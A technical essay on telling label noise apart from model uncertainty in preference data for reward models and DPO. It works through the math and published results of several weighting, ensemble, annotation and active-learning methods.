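The two kinds of uncertainty are most clearly confused in a method whose stated target is bad labels. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) observe that DPO makes its largest updates where the language model contradicts the label. They argue that mislabeled and ambiguous pairs often fall into this group, and they want to weaken the updates on them. To find these pairs, they use the spread of scores in an ensemble of reward models.

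The reward models may disagree only slightly on the pairs that the weighting is meant to find. It penalizes the correctly labeled Faroese pair but not the two near-tied email drafts.

Houliston and colleagues derive their first penalty from the same aim as DPO, with the reward r replaced by r − u, where u is the standard deviation of the response's score across the ensemble. This is pessimism, the practice of lowering uncertain rewards so that the language model avoids them. The best language model is then proportional to π_ref × exp((r − u)/β), and solving for the reward gives

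r = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z + u.

The log Z terms cancel in the difference between two responses, as they do in DPO, and the loss becomes

−log σ(m + u_w − u_l),

where u_w and u_l are the uncertainties of the preferred and rejected responses. The push on the margin is σ(−m − u_w + u_l). At a margin of 0, it falls from 0.5 to 0.378 if the preferred response is the more uncertain by 0.5, and it rises to 0.622 if the rejected response is. If both are equally uncertain, the penalty cancels, however large the uncertainty. One would expect this for two Faroese translations of the same sentence. Reversing the label turns 0.378 into 0.622, so the penalty depends on which response is uncertain and does not test whether the label is right.

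To prevent the cancellation, Houliston and colleagues multiply the reward by e^(−u/τ), where the temperature τ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward now gives

r = e^(u/τ) × [β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z].

The log Z terms no longer cancel when the two factors differ, and Houliston and colleagues drop them on the grounds that Z is usually close to 1. With a = e^(u/τ) and r̂ for the implicit reward, the loss is

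−log σ(a_w r̂_w − a_l r̂_l).

If both responses have the same factor a, this loss is −log σ(am), and the push on the margin is aσ(−am). In their 30% setting, a response of average uncertainty has a factor of 1.3. The next table compares the pushes on a pair whose responses are equally uncertain. The last column shows a third variant, which adds the sum of the two uncertainties, here 0.5, to the margin.

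| Margin | Ordinary DPO | Difference penalty | Multiplicative, factor 1.3 | Sum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 1.210 | 0.818 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.090 | 0.076 |

The multiplicative version strengthens the push wherever the margin is below about 1.1. Every margin in DPO starts at 0, so an uncertain pair starts with more influence than in ordinary DPO, and a pair whose label the model contradicts gains the most, which is the opposite of the stated intention. The version is pessimistic in a different respect, because the language model reaches a given preference probability with a smaller departure from the reference model. A factor of 1.3 on every pair has the same effect as raising β by 30%, so a probability of 88% requires an unscaled margin of only 1.54, compared with 2 in ordinary DPO.

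Whether the multiplicative rule lowers or raises the reward of an uncertain response also depends on where the zero of the scores lies, which is arbitrary. Dividing a reward of 2 by 1.3 lowers it to 1.54, but dividing −2 by 1.3 raises it to −1.54, which makes an uncertain bad response more attractive.

Houliston and colleagues trained five GPT-2 reward models, each on a random 90% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. The models' mean accuracy on the test set was about 67%. The same ensemble supplied the uncertainties for training GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) and then scored that model's responses to 500 test prompts. The right-hand column covers the 50 prompts for which the ensemble was most uncertain about the dataset's own responses.

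| Responses | Mean score, 500 prompts | Mean score, 50 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses in the dataset | 0.306 | −0.350 |
| Rejected responses in the dataset | −0.151 | −0.424 |
| Model before preference training | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| Ordinary DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Difference penalty, 30% | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Sum penalty, 30% | 0.042 | −0.349 |
| Multiplicative penalty, 30% | 0.099 | −0.083 |

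The standard errors are between 0.011 and 0.018. The multiplicative version did best in both columns. The sum penalty is the only one of the three that always reduces the influence of an uncertain pair, and at every strength it scored below ordinary DPO on the 50 most uncertain prompts. These results do not support the idea that the gain came from giving uncertain pairs less influence.

A higher effective β, rather than the uncertainty estimates, might explain the result. Houliston and colleagues chose β = 0.6 for ordinary DPO after trying 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. On an average pair, a factor of 1.3 raises the effective β to 0.78, a value they did not try. Testing ordinary DPO at β = 0.78 would show whether the uncertainty estimates contributed anything.

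The difference penalty may have carried little real information. On Houliston and colleagues' example prompt, about herbs that cure cancer, the score spreads were 0.249 for the preferred response and 0.246 for the rejected one. A standard deviation estimated from five ensemble members is uncertain by roughly a third. Houliston and colleagues then rescale the difference to a set share of the average implicit reward, which could turn a small estimation error into a substantial penalty. They also report spreads for probabilities, which average 0.039 for both preferred and rejected responses. The two probabilities in a pair add up to 1, so their spreads are always identical and a difference penalty based on them would be zero.

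The scores are weak evidence because the ensemble that guided the training also graded the results. On the 50 most uncertain prompts, it scored human-preferred responses below those of the model before preference training. On the cancer prompt, it gave 0.648 to the dataset's preferred response, which advises against using herbs, and 3.125 to a difference-penalty model's response, which lists Aperol and "Lampshade" among its remedies. The ensemble's disagreement barely revealed this error because all five members shared it. The spread of their scores was 0.272 for the list of remedies and 0.249 for the sensible answer.

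### How well disagreement predicts errors

*RewardUQ* gives a better picture of what disagreement measures because it uses larger models and held-out data. It compares head ensembles, adapter ensembles, dropout and the Bayesian linear head, with three training datasets and models of up to 32 billion parameters. Its ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. No method ranked first in every comparison, and the size and initial training of the language model mattered most. Head ensembles and the Bayesian linear head, which keep the embedding fixed, did much better with a language model already tuned for reward modeling. With a general-purpose model, they did worse than adapter ensembles and dropout.

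A weight from an ensemble of heads on a general-purpose model may rest on a poor estimate. Each pair in RewardBench, the test data, has one response marked as better, so a high ranking score there does not show that a method can tell a near tie from an unfamiliar pair.

Formenti and colleagues measured how errors vary with disagreement among the five reward models in their ensemble. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as an oracle in place of human annotators. On 37,614 held-out pairs, the ensemble's average prediction agreed with the oracle 75.7% of the time. When they sorted the pairs into tenths by the variance of the predicted probabilities, accuracy fell steadily from 92.0% in the lowest tenth to 59.4% in the highest.

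About 41% of the labels in the most uncertain tenth of pairs contradict the ensemble's prediction, compared with 8% in the least uncertain tenth. If the oracle's labels are right, a filter that drops the most uncertain tenth would discard many labels that could correct the ensemble.

The decline in accuracy does not establish that variance measures model uncertainty. If every pair had the same margin spread, the probability variance would depend only on how close the prediction was to 50%, because of the factor p(1 − p). Accuracy would still fall across the tenths, since predictions near 50% are often wrong even when the model's probabilities are correct. Formenti and colleagues' comparison of three error detectors is consistent with this concern. The middle column below gives the probability that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen correct prediction, which is 0.5 for random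 guessing.

| Score | Detection of errors | Error rate in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the average prediction to 50% | 0.707 | 47.5% |
| Variance across members | 0.670 | 40.6% |
| Mutual information | 0.654 | 39.7% |

The average prediction alone detected errors better than either measure of disagreement. A more informative test would compare pairs with the same average prediction but different variances.

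In another experiment, the same researchers trained two language models to write pairs of responses, the first to reduce disagreement among the reward models and the second to increase it. Training raised the mean variance on new prompts from 0.0051 to 0.0139, but the ensemble contradicted the oracle on 19.4% of these pairs, compared with 34.3% of pairs from the untrained models. Comparing the level of disagreement in two collections of pairs is therefore a poor way to tell which contains more errors.

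Disagreement was still useful within the trained models' pairs, where the error rate was 29.7% among pairs with high disagreement. Formenti and colleagues asked the oracle about each pair 11 times, which let them set near ties aside. High-disagreement errors made up 9.6% of all the pairs, or 7.0% counting only errors on pairs where the oracle chose the same response more than 80% of the time. So most of these errors were on pairs with a clear answer, at least in the oracle's judgment.

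### The guarantee that label noise removes

Researchers often test uncertainty estimates on questions with one right answer, where ensembles perform well. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove why, and also why the result does not carry over to ambiguous questions. They split the expected log loss of a prediction p, when the true distribution of answers is p*, into two parts:

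expected loss = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The first part is the entropy of the true answers, or label noise. The second is the extra loss from predicting p instead of p*, which Tomov and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty. This second part measures the prediction's actual error rather than doubt about the prediction, since the members of an ensemble can disagree even when their average prediction is correct.

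Without label noise, one answer has a probability of 1, and the error is −log p̄ for that answer, where p̄ is the ensemble's average prediction. The mutual information equals H(p̄) minus the members' average entropy, so it cannot exceed H(p̄). High mutual information therefore requires high entropy in the average prediction, which limits the probability it can assign to any answer, including the right one. The Faroese translation pair has a mutual information of 0.368 nats, so its average prediction has at least that much entropy. This limits either answer to a probability of about 0.88 and makes the error at least 0.13 nats. The actual error is 0.693 nats, because the average is 0.5.

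The converse holds only with high probability, even without label noise. If the members are accurate and individually confident, low mutual information usually means that the average prediction is confident too, and an accurate ensemble can rarely be both confident and wrong. The average loss bounds how often this can happen. Suppose a prediction counts as confident if it gives one answer a probability of at least 0.88. If the average loss is 0.1 and 80% of predictions are confident, at least 94% of the confident ones are right. If the average loss is 0.5 and 30% are confident, the bound guarantees only that at least 21% of the confident ones are right.

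Label noise removes both guarantees. An ensemble's average can equal the true distribution however much its members disagree. For the evenly matched Faroese lullabies, predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same mutual information, but their average of 0.5 is exactly right, so the error is 0. Conversely, if both members predict 0.5 where 98% of readers would choose one response, they do not disagree, but the error is 0.595 nats.

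The proof shows that when labels are noisy, as preference labels nearly always are, disagreement does not have to track the error of the average prediction. A weight based on disagreement may therefore not reduce the influence of the pairs that the ensemble predicts badly. Disagreement can still measure uncertainty, as it does for the lullabies, where more Faroese data would bring the two members' predictions together.

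Tomov and colleagues also measured the effect, using an ensemble of three different language models. They compared questions in pairs and calculated how often the one with the higher mutual information also had the larger error, which would be 0.50 by chance. On trivia questions with a single answer, the figure was between 0.85 and 0.87. On two sets of questions with several valid answers, it was 0.50 to 0.51 and 0.58 to 0.60. They estimated the true distributions from how often each fact occurs in Wikipedia, which is a rough substitute for asking people. Their task was question answering, so the drop may be larger or smaller for preference pairs.

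Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, cite this proof and report a similar pattern for six uncertainty scores that do not require an ensemble. The scores predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones, and adding information about ambiguity improved the predictions. That information was hard to get from the language model. With Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, the uncertainty scores reached only 0.54 to 0.55 at separating ambiguous from unambiguous questions, where guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers trained on the model's internal representations reached 0.71 to 0.73, but needed examples that people had labeled as ambiguous or unambiguous.

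## What labels are needed to tell the two uncertainties apart

Additional labels for a pair can measure how much annotators would differ over it, which neither a margin nor an ensemble's disagreement measures. Twenty labels per pair from competent annotators would show that the reward model's prediction of 50% is about right for the two email drafts and badly wrong for the Faroese translations. Many preference datasets contain only one forced choice per pair, which is not enough to show this.

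### One label per pair

Suppose 10,000 pairs have one label each. If every pair is an exact tie, every label is a coin flip and label noise is at its maximum. If all annotators agree about every pair, and the better response is first or second at random, there is no label noise. In both cases the labels are distributed as 10,000 independent fair coin flips, so the labels alone can't distinguish the two cases.

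A reward model gets around this by pooling the labels of pairs with similar text, which it treats as having similar score differences. If 1,000 pairs of similar emails have evenly split labels, the model will predict 50% for each pair, which is correct if the pairs are ties. But suppose the better draft in each pair is the one that spells the recipient's name correctly, and the model's embedding doesn't encode the spelling. The model will still predict 50%, even though no annotator was in doubt. The Faroese pair has hardly any similar pairs to pool with.

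Pooling is unnecessary when the same pair has several labels, but a few labels are only weak evidence. Three annotators will all choose the same response 25% of the time when the pair is an exact tie, and 73% of the time when nine in ten annotators favour one response.

### Three populations behind an even split

Even an unlimited number of anonymous labels leaves the source of the disagreement open. Saravanan and colleagues show this with a model in which each annotator has a stable hidden type Z. On a given pair, the annotator prefers the first response (+1), prefers the second (−1) or has no strict preference (0). The 0 covers ties, refusals and responses that the annotator finds impossible to compare. Let m(Z) be the average of these values over many judgments by annotators of type Z, and a(Z) their probability of a 0. Three numbers then describe the population's view of the pair:

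- μ, the average preference, is the mean of m(Z) across annotators.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m(Z) across annotators.
- α, the non-binary share, is the mean of a(Z) across annotators.

In the model, a forced choice turns each 0 into +1 or −1 with equal probability. The share of labels favoring the first response is then (1 + μ)/2. This formula contains neither τ nor α, so anonymous forced choices reveal only μ. When μ = 0, for example, populations with very different values of τ and α produce the same even split.

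| Population | μ | τ | α | Two annotators disagree | One annotator reverses on a repeat | Abstentions, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm, equal camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The ambiguity can also arise when labels are unevenly split. For any μ, every combination with α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² is possible. Suppose 80% of labels favour the first response, so that μ = 0.6. Every annotator might choose it 80% of the time, or 80% of annotators might always choose it while 20% always choose the other. Alternatively, 60% might prefer it and 40% have no preference, with half of those 40% picking it by chance. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test that uses only anonymous forced choices to distinguish two such populations is wrong at least half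 the time for one of them, however many labels it uses.

### Repeated labels and abstention

Repeated labels from the same annotator reveal τ. Call two labels on the same pair Y₁ and Y₂, each +1 or −1. Their product is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so

P(labels differ) = (1 − E[Y₁Y₂]) / 2.

If the labels come from two different annotators, they are independent and each has mean μ, so their expected product is μ² and they differ with probability (1 − μ²)/2.

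If both labels come from one annotator, they share the same type. The model assumes that they are independent once the type is fixed, so for a given type the expected product is m(Z)². Averaging over annotators gives μ² + τ, because the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. The two labels therefore differ with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives

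disagreement between annotators − disagreement within one annotator = τ/2.

If annotators can abstain, α can be measured more directly, as the share who do. The average preference μ is then the share choosing the first response minus the share choosing the second. The table's last two columns are both needed to separate all three populations, because τ can't be estimated from abstentions and α can't be estimated from repeated forced choices.

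For a less extreme example, suppose a pair consists of a short answer and a detailed one. Half of the annotators prefer the short answer, 30% prefer the detailed one, and 20% consider them equally good. Annotators who have a preference choose the answer they prefer 90% of the time.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Mean of m(Z)² | 0.8 × 0.64 | 0.512 |
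| τ | 0.512 − 0.16² | 0.486 |
| Share of forced choices for the short answer | (1 + 0.16)/2 | 58% |
| Disagreement between annotators | (1 − 0.16²)/2 | 48.7% |
| Disagreement within one annotator | (1 − 0.512)/2 | 24.4% |
| Abstentions, if allowed | | 20% |

The two disagreement rates differ by 24.3 percentage points, which is half of τ. Someone who saw only the 58% might call this pair a near tie, even though four in five annotators have a fairly firm preference.

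Measuring τ for a single pair takes many labels. Even if 100 annotators each judged this pair twice, the standard error would be about 0.09. But the subtraction also works for averages over a group of pairs. With 400 similar pairs and two annotators per pair, one of whom labels it twice, the standard error of the average τ is about 0.07, and this takes 1,200 labels. A developer could therefore find out whether medical questions cause more persistent disagreement than recipes do, but measuring τ separately for every training pair would be impractical.

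Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimators only on synthetic data drawn from their own model. They used a simple rule to classify the main source of disagreement as random noise, persistent disagreement or missing preferences. With 512 anonymous labels per pair, the rule's accuracy stayed near chance. Repeated labels made it possible to identify persistent disagreement, and abstentions did the same for missing preferences, but separating all three sources required both. These results confirm the algebra, but they cannot show that real annotators behave as the model assumes.

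Two of the assumptions could easily fail. Annotators who remember their earlier answer may repeat it, which lowers the disagreement within annotators and inflates τ. Annotators without a preference may also not choose at random. If half of the annotators see a tie and 70% of that half pick the longer response, while those with a preference are evenly split, 60% of the labels will favour the longer response solely because of the annotators who saw a tie.

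### What real repeat labels look like

Researchers rarely have the data for this calculation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that the same person seldom rates the same output twice in the more widely used preference datasets.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is a small exception because it let participants call two responses "about the same." Participants compared two chatbot responses to queries from their own history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments (18%), even though the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially. A forced choice would have turned those 148 judgments into ordinary preference labels.

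Ten of the participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for the 46 comparisons where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% for the 29 where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons that difference could be chance.

The 68% also limits how well any reward model can predict such labels. If a person picks their usual favourite with probability q each time, two independent answers match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.68 when q = 0.8. If q varies between comparisons, the same 68% implies an average q below 0.8. So no model could predict more than about 80% of these labels, even with perfect knowledge of each person's tendencies. However, τ cannot be estimated from these data because every participant judged different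 pairs.

Annotators can also be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. Agreement between annotators on overall similarity was only 0.37 by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. These are similarity ratings rather than preferences, but they suggest much of the disagreement was persistent.

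Ghafouri and colleagues found the opposite pattern in PRISM, where one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They also found that in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as less harmful by an average of 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Down-weighting inconsistent people may therefore change the average preference as well as reduce the noise around it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such weights would improve a reward model.

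### Reward models that predict a mean and a variance

Some researchers try to obtain the noise level from the reward model itself. Their models output a mean score and a standard deviation for each response. A large standard deviation is supposed to indicate an uncertain score, but whether it does so depends on the training labels.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, train a model called URM on HelpSteer2's numerical ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. They interpret its predicted variance as label noise and use disagreement among three URMs to estimate model uncertainty. Numerical ratings are more informative than pairwise choices here because they scatter around a mean, and the model can fit the amount of scatter. But the fitted scatter also includes the model's own errors in predicting the mean, so annotators can appear noisy on a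 subject that the model has learned badly.

Lou and colleagues also tried a second training method, which draws a random score from the predicted distribution and minimizes its squared distance from the rating R. With mean r and standard deviation s, the expected loss is

(r − R)² + s².

Training lowers this loss by shrinking s, whatever the rating is, and nothing in the formula makes s larger where ratings are noisier. This version still scored higher on RewardBench than the version that fits the scatter (92.9 against 91.7 with the same starting model). Accurate rankings are therefore little evidence that a model's variance is meaningful.

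*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURM, which learns both the mean and the standard deviation of its scores from pairwise labels alone. PURM draws the score difference from a normal distribution and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the draws. If annotators choose the first response 73% of the time, a mean difference of 1 with a standard deviation of 0 fits the labels, and so does a mean difference of 1.6 with a standard deviation of 2. If annotators split evenly, a mean difference of 0 fits with any standard deviation.

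During training, the variance shrinks on pairs where the mean difference agrees with the label and grows where it does not, because of the shape of the logistic function. On a Faroese pair whose correct label has a margin of −2.2, the model gives the label a probability of 0.10 with no spread and 0.20 with a standard deviation of 2. Raising the variance can therefore reduce the loss without correcting the preference. The resulting variance partly reflects disagreement between the model and the label, much like the weights based on a single model's margin.

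Sun and colleagues found that PURM's uncertainty estimate rose as they reversed more of the training labels, up to half, and that it was 48% to 110% higher on unfamiliar material, such as mathematics and Japanese text, than on ordinary chat. They take this as evidence that PURM detects both kinds of uncertainty. Detecting both is a drawback for choosing weights, because a high value could come from either one. The estimate also measures how much a response's score distribution overlaps with those of other responses, rather than the variance itself, so it can rise simply because reversed labels pull the mean scores closer together.

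### Two anchor labels per response

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that pairwise labels cannot determine the means and variances in a closely related model. Each response's value to an annotator is a draw from a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, and the annotator prefers the response with the higher draw. The probability of preferring the first response is

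Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Adding a constant to every mean leaves this unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number.

Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by a common factor would not change the ratios between weights such as 1/s², and only those ratios matter. But annotators compare responses only within a prompt, so the factor can differ from prompt to prompt. Doubling every mean and standard deviation on the email prompts alone would change no predicted preference, but it would cut the weights of the email pairs to a quarter. Only the network's tendency to treat different prompts alike prevents this, and that tendency is not tested by the labels.

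The remedy that Fang and colleagues propose is to add two yes-or-no labels for each response: whether its value exceeds a low threshold t₁, and whether it exceeds a higher threshold t₂. One can think of these as "acceptable" and "good". The probability of exceeding a threshold t is Φ((r − t)/s). If z₁ and z₂ are the values of Φ⁻¹ for the two probabilities, then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s z₁.

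Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of annotators call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If 69% call another response acceptable and 50% call it good, then z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is 0, so the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The formulas require these percentages, which a single annotator's answers do not provide. With one set of anchor labels per response, the model must again pool similar responses.

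Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with several preference labels per pair, using the share of votes for each response as the training target. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for models with 3 billion parameters. The last column covers three versions with different sources of anchor labels.

| Training data | Bradley–Terry | Mean and variance, no anchors | Mean and variance, two anchors |
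|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |

Predicting a variance without anchors made little difference, as the theory suggests. The anchors helped on this benchmark, but on a second one, PPE-P, the Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref reached 59.3%, ahead of two anchored versions at 56.3% and 58.2%.

The gains are hard to attribute to better variances because the anchor labels did not come from people. Fang and colleagues produced them by applying two thresholds to the scores of an existing reward model or of a language model acting as judge, so only the anchored models learned from a strong outside judge. Training a plain Bradley–Terry model with the same extra labels would show how much of the improvement came from the information in those labels. For the same reason, the fitted standard deviations may describe how predictable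 the judge's scores are rather than how much people disagree. Anchors did weaken the strong correlation between predicted means and standard deviations, and the method recovered both in simulations with known values.

### Disagreement between groups

Persistent disagreement between annotators is label noise only for a model whose inputs leave out what the disagreement depends on. Suppose half of the annotators like short answers, half like detailed ones, and each person chooses their preferred kind 90% of the time. Across all annotators, the labels split evenly, with a variance of 0.25. Of this, 0.09 is the variance within each group (0.9 × 0.1), and 0.16 is the variance between the groups.

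For a reward model that receives only the prompt and the responses, the label noise is 0.25, and extra labels will not reduce it. If the model also receives the annotator's group, it can learn both groups' probabilities, and the remaining noise is 0.09. If the model can instead use a person's earlier labels but has none for a new annotator, the difference of 0.16 is uncertainty about which group that person belongs to, which more data would reduce. A single label from that person moves the odds between the groups to 90 to 10, and the probability that the person makes the same kind of choice next time is then 0.82.

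The figures 0.16 and 0.09 are the same as for the two-member Faroese ensemble, but there 0.16 was the variance between reward models, and here it is the variance between people. A developer cannot tell from the decomposition which of the two it is, and so doesn't know whether to collect labels from Faroese readers or information about annotators.

A large τ is also not enough to decide how to handle the disagreement. One annotator may understand "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", and each may apply that reading with perfect consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks cannot detect this. Clearer instructions would remove such a disagreement, while a reward model that takes the annotator's identity as an input would learn to reproduce it.

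### Three checks on a weight

The definitions of label noise and model uncertainty imply three ways to find out what a weight responds to, and each requires new labels or more training.

Repeated labels can help show whether low weights come from label noise. In this test, competent annotators relabel a few hundred low-weight pairs and a few hundred high-weight pairs. If label noise caused the low weights, the low-weight pairs should show more disagreement. If they don't, the low weights have another cause. The type of disagreement to measure depends on the model's inputs. If the model isn't given the annotator's identity, the test should measure disagreement between annotators. If it is given the identity and has learned each annotator's preferences well, the test should measure how often annotators disagree with their own earlier labels. In the example of the short and detailed answers,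 disagreement was 48.7% between annotators and 24.4% within them.

Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for text classifiers in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*. They trained one output to predict annotator disagreement and used the spread among several prediction heads to measure model uncertainty. On restaurant reviews, with the small language model DistilBERT, the dedicated output had a correlation of 0.74 with the share of annotators who answered "unknown", compared with 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble. A higher correlation is expected, since the output was trained on annotator disagreement. On emotion labels the correlation was only 0.18, so training on disagreement does not guarantee a good estimate of it.

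**Adding related data can show whether a low weight comes from model uncertainty or annotator noise.** Suppose the weight is (2p − 1)², which is 0 when the model predicts 50% and 1 when it is certain. The email pair and the Faroese pair both start at 0. After training on 500 more Faroese pairs, the model might predict 98% for the correct translation, which would raise the weight to 0.92 and show that the original 0 came from model uncertainty. Training on more emails should leave the email pair's weight near 0, because that weight comes from annotator noise. The added pairs must be relevant, as Young's construction illustrates, and should not include the test pair itself. Removing most of the data on a well-covered subject runs the same check in reverse and is often easier. Both versions need several training runs, since weights can also change with the random seed.

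To tell the two uncertainties apart, a developer can plant pairs with flipped labels and pairs that are correctly labeled but rare. The developer can create rare pairs with reliable labels by choosing a subject that experts have already labeled and withholding nearly all of its data from training. The next table shows how three ideal weights would behave. The first falls as label noise rises, the second falls as model uncertainty rises, and the third is the probability that the label has not been flipped.

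| Pair | Weight for label noise | Weight for model uncertainty | Weight for flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common subject, clear, correct label | High | High | High |
| Common subject, near tie | Low | High | About 1 − flip rate |
| Common subject, clear, flipped label | High | High | Low |
| Rare subject, clear, correct label | High | Low | High |
| Rare subject, clear, flipped label | High | Low | Low |

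Label noise and model uncertainty are properties of the pair, so reversing the recorded label should change only the third weight, if the model has not trained on that label. A developer can test this by computing each weight for both versions of every planted pair.

The single-model formula for the probability of a clean label passes half of this test. In the earlier example, the correct Faroese label had a weight of 0.31, and reversing it would raise the weight to 0.97, so the weight changes with the label but in the wrong direction.

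## Why uncertain pairs can carry the most information

If a pair's weight falls as the model's uncertainty rises, a correct label on a rare subject has little influence. What is lost depends on how much the model could have learned from that label. For a reward that is linear in known features, this amount can be calculated, and it grows with the model's uncertainty about the pair.

### The information in one label

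Suppose the score of a response is θᵀz, where z is a list of the response's features and θ is a list of unknown coefficients. If φ is the first response's features minus the second's, the score difference is θᵀφ, and under Bradley–Terry the probability of preferring the first response is p = σ(θᵀφ).

Before any labels arrive, give each coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and precision λ, where precision is one divided by the variance. The loss on a label, −log σ(m), has second derivative p(1 − p) with respect to the margin, whichever response the label favours. The curvature of the negative log-posterior after a set of labels is therefore

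H = λI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) identifies the sum as the Fisher information of the labels, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. With enough data, the posterior is approximately normal with covariance H⁻¹, so the variance of a pair's margin is φᵀH⁻¹φ.

A new label adds p(1 − p)φφᵀ to H. The entropy of a normal distribution is a constant minus ½ log det H, and the new label multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)φᵀH⁻¹φ. The approximate information gain is therefore

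½ log(1 + p(1 − p) φᵀH⁻¹φ).

The quantity φᵀH⁻¹φ is the model's uncertainty about the margin. It is also the pair's leverage, because a label for the first response moves the fitted margin by approximately

(1 − p) φᵀH⁻¹φ / (1 + p(1 − p) φᵀH⁻¹φ).

The less precisely the existing data determine a pair's margin, the more a new label can change the estimate. A weight that shrinks as the uncertainty φᵀH⁻¹φ grows therefore reduces the influence of the most informative labels the most.

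The approximation is most accurate when the gain is small. One binary label can convey at most log 2, or 0.693 nats, but for a near tie the formula gives a larger value when the leverage is above 12.

For a language model, the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters replaces φ, and H becomes hard to compute. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) inverts the curvature of the DPO loss exactly for a log-linear model. For a language model, which has millions of trainable parameters even with low-rank adapters, it uses an approximation that drops part of the curvature. Shen and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the linear formula only to the reward model's last layer. *RewardUQ* uses a simplified H that avoids recomputing the whole sum whenever the coefficients change.

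### A common feature and a rare one

Suppose 400 training pairs differ only in whether an email has a polite closing, and 8 differ only in whether a Faroese verb is correct. Each difference is coded as 1, each coefficient has a prior precision of 1, and all predictions are close to 50%, so each label adds about 0.25 to the precision of the corresponding coefficient.

| | Polite closing | Faroese verb |
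|---|---|---|
| Labels so far | 400 | 8 |
| Precision of the coefficient | 101 | 3 |
| Leverage of the next pair | 0.0099 | 0.33 |
| Shift in the margin from one more label | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| Information in one more label (nats) | 0.0012 | 0.040 |

The next Faroese label carries about 32 times as much information as the next email label. Without the approximation, the mutual information for these normal distributions is 0.037 nats for the Faroese label and almost unchanged for the email label.

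Suppose the true coefficient of the Faroese verb is 1, so that 73% of annotators would choose the correct version. If we replace the logistic curve with its tangent at 0, the average estimate from the 8 labels is 2/(1 + 2), or 0.67. If a weighting rule gives these pairs a weight of 0.2, the labels contribute a precision of 0.4 instead of 2, and the average estimate falls to 0.4/1.4, or 0.29. The full logistic equation, with the labels at their expected frequencies, gives 0.63 and 0.26. The same weight on the 400 email pairs would do little harm, because a true coefficient of 1 would still be estimated at 0.95.

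The shrinkage comes from the prior. If there were no prior and training ran to convergence, giving all 8 pairs a weight of 0.2 would not change the estimate here, because no other pair involves the Faroese verb. In practice, penalties on large parameters and a limited number of training passes act much like a prior.

### Choosing pairs by mutual information

Researchers in active learning, who study which examples are worth paying to label, have long treated model uncertainty as a reason to seek out a pair. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, choose the query whose answer has the highest mutual information with the model's parameters. Computed directly, this requires updating the model for every candidate query and every possible answer. They use the equivalent form

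H(p̄) − mean of H(p_k),

which needs only the predictions of the plausible models. This is the model-uncertainty term from the entropy decomposition, put to use as a reason to collect a label.

A query scores highly when the individual models are confident but their average prediction is uncertain. The Faroese pair scores 0.368. The email pair scores 0 because every plausible model gives the two responses an even chance of being preferred, so no label could favour one model over another. Selecting queries by total entropy would rank the two pairs equally.

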